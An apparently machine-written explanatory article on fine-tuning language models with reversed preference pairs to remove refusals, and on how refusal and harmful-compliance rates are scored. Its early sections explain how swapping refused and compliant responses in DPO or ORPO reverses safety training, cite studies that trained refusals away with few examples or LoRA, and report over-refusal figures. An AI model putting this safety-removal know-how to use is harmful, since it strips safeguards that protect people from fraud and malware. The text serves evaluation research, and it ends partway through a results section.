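# Fine-tuning on paired refused and compliant responses: whether it removes safety behaviours, and how this is measured

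## How refusals are trained, and how paired responses can reverse the training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline some of them. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of examples, a step called fine-tuning, to produce a chat model that answers questions and refuses certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or malicious software. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model towards answering requests it used to decline, because some companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and others sell fine-tuning as a service.

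The developers of OLMo 3 publish intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can see when refusals appear during training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the 7-billion-parameter model harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test set. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests whose answers a judge (here another language model) marks as harmful. It was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end of training. Nearly all of the fall came from that first stage, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. A later stage that used preferences between responses raised the rate. Some of the base model's harmless answers may be off-topic rather than refusals, so its attack success rate doesn't show how often it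 refused.

### Refusal by imitation

The imitation stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer supplies requests together with the responses that the model ought to give, and training makes those responses more probable. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write out the loss, the quantity that training drives down. For a single example it is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x, y_{<n})$$

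Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a request, and $y = (y_1,\dots,y_n)$ for the target response of $n$ tokens. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_t$ after the request and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Training lowers the average loss over the examples. The loss is near zero when the model is already almost certain to produce the target, and it grows as the target becomes less probable.

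This formula has no term for safety. The model learns to refuse from its training data, in which the developer mixes ordinary requests and answers with harmful requests paired with refusals. By adding only 1,000 refusals to 20,000 ordinary examples, Lu and colleagues got two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to reject more than 90% of harmful requests, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reject 75%. The models also began to reject over 20% of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal.

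Both results have the same explanation. A training step on request $x$ also changes the response to another request $x'$, roughly in proportion to how similarly the two requests affect the model's weights. Harmful requests are similar in this sense, so training a model to refuse some of them makes it refuse the rest. Harmless requests that look harmful are similar enough that the model refuses them too. Compliance should generalise in the same way, so training a model to comply with a few harmful requests should make it comply with many, although Lu and colleagues tested only refusals.

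### Learning from pairs

A preference pair is two responses to the same request, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. In safety training, the preferred response to a harmful request is a refusal and the rejected one complies. Both can come from the model itself. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on safety training in many languages, describes sampling three answers to each harmful request and adding one refusal forced by a system instruction. That project applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then trains on preferences.

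The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. After an SFT stage, developers fit a separate reward model that scores responses, on the assumption that the probability of people preferring one response to another depends on the difference between the two scores. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss, computed directly on the pairs, can replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the gain of a response $y$, which measures how much likelier the response has become since training began:

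$$g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss for one pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. Here $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability of a whole response under the model in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference.

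At the start of training, both gains are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. The loss falls as the winner's gain rises relative to the loser's. It depends only on the gap between the two gains, so both responses can become less probable as long as the loser's probability falls faster. Each training step gives a pair more weight when the model ranks it in the wrong order, and less as the model corrects the order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

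Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, dropped the frozen copy and folded the imitation stage into the same loss. For one pair, the loss of odds ratio preference optimization is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

with

$$\log P_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

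$P_\theta$ is a typical per-token probability, averaged over the $n$ tokens of the response. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference methods, notes that this averaging corrects for length, which is useful here because a refusal may be one sentence and a compliant answer a page. The first term is SFT on the preferred response. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, lowers the odds of the rejected response relative to those of the preferred one.

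### Swapping the labels

Neither loss contains any notion of harm. Write $y_R$ for the refusal and $y_C$ for the compliant response to one harmful request, and let $m$ be the quantity inside DPO's logistic function when the refusal is the preferred response:

$$m = \beta\,[\,g(y_R) - g(y_C)\,]$$

Safety training minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$ and so drives $m$ up. Exchanging the two labels changes the sign of $m$ and nothing else, which leaves $-\log\sigma(-m)$, and minimising that drives $m$ down. The gradients, which tell the training procedure how to alter the weights, are

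$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\nabla_\theta m, \qquad \nabla_\theta\big[-\log\sigma(-m)\big] = \sigma(m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The updates from the original and flipped labels point in opposite directions along the same line. At the start of training, $m=0$ and both weights are one half, so the updates are also equal in size. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this property to study attackers who flip a few labels in a preference dataset. In the simplified class of models they analyse, a flip shifts a pair's gradient by a fixed vector that can be computed before training. In a neural network, the shift is $\nabla_\theta m$, which changes as the weights change.

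In an idealised case, further preference training can reverse safety training exactly. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible outcome of preference training under a reward $s(x,y)$ is a model that gives each response its reference probability multiplied by $e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If safety training under $s$ has turned a model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$ in this way, $\pi_1$ can be trained again with itself as the reference, the same $\beta$ and the reward $-s$. The new factor $e^{-s/\beta}$ cancels the old one and restores $\pi_0$, the model before it learned to refuse.

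Real training has no such guarantee. A few hundred or a few thousand pairs provide little information about $s$ on other requests, and commercial chat models have gone through several stages of training whose data outsiders do not have. The loss on a pair with a fixed label also never reaches zero, however wide the gap, so the formula does not show when the original model has been restored and training should stop. A run may leave refusals in place or continue until it damages other abilities.

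Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in ORPO reverses the odds term, as it does DPO's loss, and makes the compliant answer the new target of the imitation term. The two methods also affect a firmly refusing model differently. DPO's loss depends on how much the model has changed since training began, so every pair starts with the same weight of one half. ORPO's odds term depends on the current odds, so if the model gives the refusal much higher odds than the compliant answer, the term starts near full strength and weakens only once the compliant answer has the higher odds.

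### What the pair adds to imitation

The loss in plain SFT on compliant answers has no term for the refusal, so training can also make unwanted responses more probable. In a small pilot, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on the preferred responses of a dialogue dataset. The rejected responses also became more probable, even though the model never saw them in training, because it had learned the style of the whole dataset. Training on pairs adds a term that explicitly penalises the response to avoid.

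Training a model to imitate compliant responses (SFT) can also make refusals less likely. Probabilities over the next token sum to one, so if a model is nearly certain to open with an apology, an answer can become more likely only if the apology becomes less likely. The pilot began from a model without a strong tendency to refuse, so the probabilities of both kinds of response could rise. For a chat model, SFT and a paired method therefore differ in how much they suppress refusals, and only experiments can measure that difference.

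Some evidence comes from training models to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did this with three base models, by SFT and by ORPO, and tested them on 420 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, some plain and others disguised. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts written to look suspicious.

| Model | Attack success, base | Attack success, SFT | Attack success, ORPO | Over-refusal, SFT | Over-refusal, ORPO |
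|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 34.3% | 1.2% | 59.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 7.4% | 3.8% | 62.4% | 32.0% |

ORPO cut attack success more than SFT did in all three models, though in Qwen3 the error ranges overlap. It also produced less over-refusal, so the models had not simply learned to decline everything. The comparison is less controlled than Nguyen and colleagues present it, because the two methods used different data. The SFT data held 16,000 harmless examples and 4,000 on safety, whereas the ORPO data consisted of 11,179 pairs built from the safety material. This difference may explain part of ORPO's lead. The results also don't establish that a method that is better at instilling refusals is better at removing them.

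### Fine-tuning without pairs

The first demonstrations that fine-tuning undoes refusals did not use paired responses. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. The share of test requests whose answers got the worst score on a five-point harm scale rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama 2-Chat 7B, it rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with fifty. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight open models from five organisations on 100 examples. The models violated their safety rules on 0 to 25.5% of test requests before training and on 98 to 99.5% afterwards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) cut the share of test requests that this much larger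 model refused from 95% to 0.6%, for less than $200, and suggested trying DPO next. Later researchers treated it as settled that refusals can be trained away, and studied which training objectives do it, in which models, and with what side effects.

Lermen and colleagues did not touch the original weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves them frozen and trains a small addition. Where a layer of the model turns an input $x$ into an output $h=Wx$ by means of a weight matrix $W$, LoRA computes

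$$h = Wx + BAx$$

and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, two thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. The finished addition is a small file that people can share and attach like a plug-in. Detaching it restores the original model, refusals included.

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviours without harmful data. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of worst-scored answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2-Chat 7B. If refusals fall after training on reversed pairs, an equal amount of harmless fine-tuning might therefore have caused some of the fall. Measuring how much is due to the pairs requires a comparison run on harmless data.

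### Four questions about removal, and two kinds of absence

Paired training reliably removes refusals if the refusals stop, if they also stop on unseen requests and in other models, if competent answers replace them, and if the change lasts.

A falling refusal rate shows only that a model refuses less often. Harmful compliance means giving the help requested in a harmful prompt, and a model can stop refusing without complying, by changing the subject or producing nonsense. Lermen and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases and also had a person read the answers, while Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the harm. The two methods measure different things, and each has its own errors.

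In early experiments, the effect of the training carried over strongly to unseen requests. Yang and colleagues drew their 200 test questions from three categories of harm that they had kept out of the training data. Although they trained only in English, the altered Llama 2-Chat 13B violated its rules on 98.5% of the same questions in Chinese. The effect varied more between models. Training on the same ten examples raised the rate of harmful responses to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only to 50% for Llama 2-Chat 7B.

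The models also seemed to keep their general abilities. In *Shadow Alignment*, Llama 2-Chat 13B's average score on six general benchmarks fell from 55.8 to 55.1, and Lermen and colleagues' model went from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Such tests show that a model still knows school and university subjects, but they are weaker evidence that its answers to harmful requests are any good. A low harm score can also mislead, because it may reflect lost ability rather than safety. Qi and colleagues found that longer training on Alpaca did not always make answers more harmful, and suspected that the model had become worse at answering.

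There is the least evidence on whether the change lasts. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, 23.0% of its answers received the worst score, compared with 91.8% without the safe examples and 1.8% before fine-tuning. A modest amount of safety data thus offers some protection during training. Realignment, which means training a model to refuse again after its refusals have weakened, is a separate test.

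How easily refusals return may depend on whether fine-tuning removed or suppressed them. A refusal is removed if it has stopped because its internal basis is gone. This would be the case if requests for help with robbing a bank and with opening an account there produced internal states that no longer differed in any way connected with harm. A refusal is suppressed if it has stopped although the model still has what it needs to refuse. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that looks like suppression. Llama 3.1 8B declined to explain how to rob a bank, but began to explain after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The paper tested the model with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as harmfulness from a model's internal states. The probe had been fitted before the fine-tuning,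 and it still classified the request as harmful afterwards.

A fine-tuned model may stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but no longer acts on the difference. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but Cao and colleagues point out that the repairs differ, since the first model has to relearn the distinction and the second only has to act on it again. A probe alone cannot show which has happened, because it detects what information the model's internal states contain, not whether the model uses it. Fine-tuning could destroy the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it while leaving the recognition intact.

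## How a fall in refusals is scored, and where the scores mislead

A researcher has to establish what the model now produces instead of refusing before asking whether training has removed the refusal or only suppressed it. A test can yield thousands of answers, too many to read, so most researchers label them using a list of phrases or another model. These methods can give very different refusal rates for the same answers.

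### Four kinds of answer

A model can respond to a harmful request by refusing, deflecting, complying or producing incoherent text. When it deflects, it stays near the topic but doesn't provide what the user asked for, perhaps offering general safety advice instead. Incoherent text is too garbled or repetitive to mean anything.

In an invented example, a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests, fine-tunes it on pairs that mark the compliant response as preferred, and sends the same requests again.

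| Kind of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95 | 10 |
| Deflection | 2 | 25 |
| Compliance | 3 | 30 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 35 |

The refusal rate has fallen by 85 points, but harmful compliance has risen by only 27. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance would suggest the model now helps with 90 requests, when it helps with 30. The 35 incoherent answers may be a sign that training damaged the model, but only a test of general ability could confirm this.

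Researchers differ in how they define refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology. It counts everything else as refusal, including nonsense and answers that merely repeat the request. By that rule, refusals in the invented example fell from 97 to 70.

People can tell most of these categories apart. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters labelled compliance, refusal and coherence separately in a sample of 300 answers. They agreed on compliance in 89.0% of cases and on refusal in 90.3%. Raw agreement can flatter, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

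$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.80 for compliance and 0.82 for refusal. For coherence it was only 0.24, despite 85.2% raw agreement. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so chance alone would have produced most of the matches.

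### Matching refusal phrases

The method that takes the least compute searches each answer for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used a list of twelve, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of them. This method misses refusals that use other words and wrongly counts compliant answers as refusals if they contain a disclaimer with a listed phrase. It also counts deflections and incoherent text as non-refusals, so treating every non-refusal as compliance gives a compliance rate that is too high.

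Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured that error in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They collected answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get around a model's refusals, and had five people rate how fully each of 1,361 answers complied with the request. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39).

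The result also depends on how much of the answer the program searches. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested open models after abliteration, which removes refusals by editing a model's weights directly instead of fine-tuning it. Young scored answers to 972 harmful requests both by phrase matching and with WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusals and harmful content. Across 42 edited models, matching on the whole answer (up to 512 tokens) found an average of 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, mainly because it picked up disclaimers late in long answers. Matching on only the first 100 tokens reduced the average gap to 0.5 points, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The two methods still differed by an average of 7.0 points per model.

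Phrase matching and WildGuard agreed fairly well on the unedited models, with a kappa of 0.73, but kappa fell to 0.40 on the larger edited models. A method that works on the original model may therefore work less well on the altered one, and a before-and-after comparison needs it to work on both. Young had no human labels, so these figures don't show which method was wrong.

In paired training, the rejected responses are refusals, and they usually contain the phrases on the list used to detect refusals. Training can therefore make those phrases rare without making the model any more helpful.

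### The probability of refusal tokens

A refusal often shows in the first token, so a researcher can estimate how likely a model is to refuse without generating an answer at all. Arditi and colleagues chose for each family of models a small set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that typically open its refusals. They added up the probabilities $p_t$ that the model gives to these tokens at the start of its answer and took the log-odds:

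$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

The score can detect changes that don't show up in finished answers. If training lowers the probability of a refusal token from 99.9% to 90%, the score drops from 6.9 to 2.2, but a model that always picks the most likely token will still start its answer with the refusal token every time.

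This measure is weak because it is hard to predict the rest of an answer from one token. For Llama 3, the set of refusal tokens contains only "I", which could begin either "I cannot" or "I can help with that". The set is also based on how the original model usually begins its refusals. After fine-tuning, a model might begin with "Sure" and then decline, or start its refusals with other words, and the score would fall even though the model still refused. Arditi and colleagues used the measure to filter requests and to compare candidate interventions quickly, but generated full answers for their main results.

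### Judges of refusal

A language model that reads the whole answer can in principle classify it correctly despite a stray apology or unusual wording. To compare how well different judges do this, Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 answers by hand. The answers came from 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and half of the answers were to versions that the researchers had rephrased, translated or encoded. Phrase matching reached a kappa of 0.37 against the human labels, WildGuard 0.61 and GPT-4o 0.79. Several models of 7 or 8 billion parameters reached about 0.81 after fine-tuning on 2,640 of the labels. Part of their lead comes from learning these annotators' definition of fulfilment, so they may do less well under another definition.

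Judge models can also fail by refusing to give a verdict. Llama 3 8B, when prompted to reason step by step before judging, had a kappa of −0.51. It refused to judge material because of the harmful request it contained, and Xie and colleagues counted these refusals as disagreement.

Some answers decline one part of a request and help with another. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a judge with a third label, partial refusal, which counts as half a refusal. GPT-4o, used as the judge, agreed with a human annotator on 248 of 250 answers, and both disagreements were between partial and full refusal. But the requests were harmless or borderline, and answers to them are probably easier to classify than a long, hedged answer to a harmful request.

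Even a perfect refusal classifier would not measure harmful compliance. Young also ran the answers through a classifier from the HarmBench test suite, which labels whether an answer carries out the harmful request. It marked as harmful 75.1% of the larger edited models' answers that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals, so by these two classifiers about a quarter of those answers were not harmful compliance. Across all the edited models, 65.8% of non-refusals were cut off at the 512-token limit.

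### Judges of harmfulness

Harmfulness judges check for compliance directly, but they differ on what counts. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that such judges mix. An obviously absurd "fake news" story does what the request asked but couldn't cause harm.

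Wan and colleagues applied eight scoring methods to the same answers from two Llama models. One of the researchers labelled by hand the 1,040 answers to a jailbreak that rarely worked, and found 48 successes, or 4.6%. The rates in the last column are calculated from the error counts for four of the methods.

| Method | Successes missed, of 48 | Answers wrongly counted | Rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
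| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

Of these four, OpenAI's moderation service came closest to the human rate, but it found only 13 of the 48 successes, and its false alarms happened to offset its misses. It has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of the misses. It also receives only the answer, so it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A judge can therefore produce an accurate total while misclassifying many individual responses. The human labels come from a single person, and another annotator might have labelled some responses differently.

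The same team also scored an intervention that erases the internal signal for refusal. All eight scoring methods rated it far more effective than the jailbreak, but for Llama 3 8B the gap between the two ranged from 58.1 to 91.0 points on the same answers, depending on the method. So the choice of method is unlikely to hide a large fall in refusals, but it can change the measured size of that fall by about a third.

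When a judge grades responses on a scale, the success rate also depends on the cutoff. From one set of grades from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3, and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Qi and colleagues counted only 5s for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat, so their rates are not comparable with those of studies that count any harmful answer.

Harmfulness judges often overestimate harm. *SARSteer* (2025), a defence for models that take audio input, compared its judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe answers and missed only 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to explain the danger or suggest a lawful alternative. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the main judge likewise counted 5 of 97 answers as compliant although both raters had read them as safe, and it made no errors in the other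 direction.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse judge performance, based on more than 6,000 human labels of answers from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges performed close to chance. The HarmBench classifier, for instance, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests. But people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out nearly all the plain refusals. The result therefore applies to answers that are difficult to judge, and doesn't mean that judges perform close to chance on a normal test set. Fine-tuning that produces many deflections and half-answers would, however, make difficult cases more common.

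Adding more judges does not reliably correct scoring errors. On some requests in this audit, the judges were almost unanimous and still contradicted the human labels. Young's two language-model judges of refusal agreed at a kappa of 0.82, which shows that they apply similar standards, but both could still be wrong.

### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

A refusal sentence at the start of a harmful answer can also cause an automated judge to miss the harm. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added such a sentence to 282 otherwise unchanged answers labelled harmful in a public test set. WildGuard classified 67.4% of the original answers as harmful. At least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict to harmless for 37.7% of the 282 answers, which was more than half of those it had correctly detected. Neutral sentences in the same position changed the verdict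 for only 0.7%.

The likely cause is the training data. Developers often use a safety-trained model to write the harmless examples and a model without safety training to write the harmful ones. WildGuard's data contain 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless, so a classifier trained on them is unlikely to learn that an answer can contain both a refusal and harmful content. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe answers were much less affected. Refusal sentences changed their verdicts on 5.6% and 4.9% of the answers, about as often as neutral sentences did. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because these classifiers also differ from WildGuard in other ways.

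This shortcut can distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a model sometimes apologises before helping, and after paired training it gives the same help without the apology. The content is no more harmful, but a classifier with this weakness will flag more of it as harmful. The added sentences also affect WildGuard's separate refusal label, which Young's refusal rates are based on. For 51.5% of the harmful answers, at least one added sentence changed that label from compliance to refusal.

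### Grading how useful an answer is

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure what a person with a harmful aim would gain from an answer. A language model decides whether the answer refuses, then grades from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both grades to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

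A refusal scores 0, and so does an incoherent answer with the lowest grade on both counts. This score was only 0.01 higher than the human ratings on average, compared with 0.48 for phrase matching, and its typical error was 0.08 per answer. The HarmBench classifier had almost the same small bias.

Souly and colleagues traced the gap between phrase matching and human ratings to jailbreaks making the answers worse. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals, so a lower score could only mean a worse answer. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. This doesn't show that fine-tuned models lose quality in the same way, because jailbreaks distort the request and fine-tuning doesn't. Dolphin itself often gave detailed harmful answers.

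StrongREJECT grades answers on how specific and convincing they are but has no separate grade for correctness, so confident, false instructions can score highly. The version reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also includes the instruction to "Err on the side of giving higher scores" when in doubt. Averaging hides how the scores are distributed. A mean of 0.25 could come from a model that gave 25 perfect answers and 75 refusals, or from a far less dangerous one that gave 100 answers, each with a 2 for both specificity and convincingness.

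### What a judge's errors do to a rate

A judge of harmfulness has two error rates. Its sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of harmless answers that it passes, which makes $1-q_0$ its false positive rate. If the true share of harmful answers is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

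A hypothetical judge has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. If 2% of a model's answers are harmful before fine-tuning, the judge correctly flags 1.9% of all answers and wrongly flags 4.9%, giving a measured rate of 6.8%. If 60% are harmful after fine-tuning, it correctly flags 57% and wrongly flags 2%, giving 59%. The measured rate before fine-tuning is more than three times the true rate because almost every answer is harmless and could be wrongly flagged, while the rate after fine-tuning is nearly right. The measured increase is therefore about 52 points, compared with a true increase of 58.

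A judge with a good kappa can still overstate a low rate. The judge in *SARSteer* had a kappa of 0.81, but its error counts imply a sensitivity of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 13.7%. On similar answers, it would report a true rate of 2% as about 15%.

Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating them from a sample of answers with human labels and then computing

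$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the invented judge, this correction turns 6.8% back into 2% and 59% back into 60%. The denominator is 0.9, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate shifts the estimate by 1.1 points. For a judge close to chance, the denominator is close to zero. At 0.1, the same error shifts the estimate by 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes this instability for weak judges in general.

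That paper also points out that using one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them. Fine-tuning can easily break this assumption. Suppose the judge still catches 95% of harmful answers, but the new model produces many deflections and the judge's false positive rate rises from 5% to 20%. If 30% of the answers are truly harmful, the judge labels 42.5% of them harmful, and correcting with the old error rates only lowers this to 41.7%. To avoid this, a researcher would need human labels for answers from both the original and the fine-tuned model.

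### Variation between runs

Even with a perfect judge, the result of a single run depends partly on chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices made during training, which in fine-tuning can include the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the matrix $A$.

Young measured how much the seed matters in abliteration, where an automated search chooses the edit. For ten combinations of model and method, Young repeated the search with a second seed. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two runs of combination $i$, the standard deviation of a single run is

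$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

With $n=10$ this came to 9.2 points (9.15 before further rounding). The difference between two independent runs varies more, by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which gives 12.9 points. Young took twice that, 25.9 points, as the smallest difference between two single runs that would exceed seed noise. Only 5 of 16 comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a difference that large. Using more test requests would not help, because with 972 the sampling error in a refusal rate is already at most about 3 points, much less than the variation between seeds.

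The threshold is uncertain. The ten repeats came from models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, but Young applied the result to models of 22 to 32 billion. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is also wide, from 6.4 to 16.1 points. If the noise is assumed to shrink as the refusal rate approaches 0 or 100%, only one of the 16 comparisons passes. Fine-tuning may also be more or less variable than a search for weight edits. Still, a fall from 95% to 10% is far larger than noise of this size, whereas a 10-point difference between two training methods, each run once, could easily be chance.

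### Requests that models already answer

How far refusals can fall also depends on how many requests the model refused before it was edited. Young's 972 requests came from five collections of prompts meant to be harmful, but the unedited models refused only 56% to 90% of them and answered the rest.

Some requests used to test refusal are not harmful enough for models to refuse. Souly and colleagues found that one widely used set includes a question about cannabis edibles that GPT-4 readily answered. For their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, they kept only requests that current models from the major providers refused. Xie and colleagues deliberately included contested categories, such as legal advice, so that developers could decide which ones mattered to them. On their 440 requests, GPT-4o gave the requested help in 30% of cases, Llama 3 70B in 35% and Mistral 7B in 67%. If fine-tuning brought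 both Llama and Mistral to 70%, their final scores would be identical, but the training would have raised Llama's compliance by 35 points and Mistral's by 3.

Researchers can reduce the problem by looking only at requests that the original model refused. Arditi and colleagues dropped harmful requests whose refusal-token score was below zero, and Young reported, alongside the overall rates, the share of each model's original refusals that remained after the edit. This sets the starting refusal rate at 100%, so the rate can only stay the same or fall. After any change to the weights, the model may comply with requests that it only just refused before, which is another reason to include a comparison run on harmless data.

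## Reversed preferences on Llama 2 and Baichuan 2: one method, opposite results

*On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs* (Yi, Ye et al., 2024) tested what the refusals in preference pairs contribute by training one copy of a model to imitate compliant answers and another to prefer those answers over refusals. It did this with four chat models: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Baichuan's Baichuan 2. Newer models have long replaced these 2023 models, but the results still matter because training on the reversed pairs left refusals intact in one model, removed most of them in another and severely damaged a third.

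### The same answers, with and without refusals

The compliant answers came from TDC, a set of harmful requests for testing models. Yi and colleagues used SFT to train each model to imitate these answers. For reversed DPO, they marked the same answers as preferred and the model's own refusals as rejected. Both methods used the same requests and compliant answers, unlike in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of SFT and ORPO.

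Even so, the comparison doesn't quite isolate the refusal. Write $\Delta = g(y_C)-g(y_R)$ for how much more training has raised the compliant answer than the refusal. The reversed DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_C\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_R\mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets works like SFT, and the second penalises the refusal. The factor in front, which SFT lacks, shrinks as the gap widens, so the push towards the compliant answer can weaken while that answer is still improbable. DPO therefore differs from SFT in both the refusal term and the factor, and a third run with the factor but without the refusal term would separate their effects.

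### Results on the four models

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. Before training, the judge marked 4 of Llama 2 7B's answers to them (0.77%) as harmful. SFT raised this to 509 answers (97.88%). After reversed DPO, the rate was 0.77% again.

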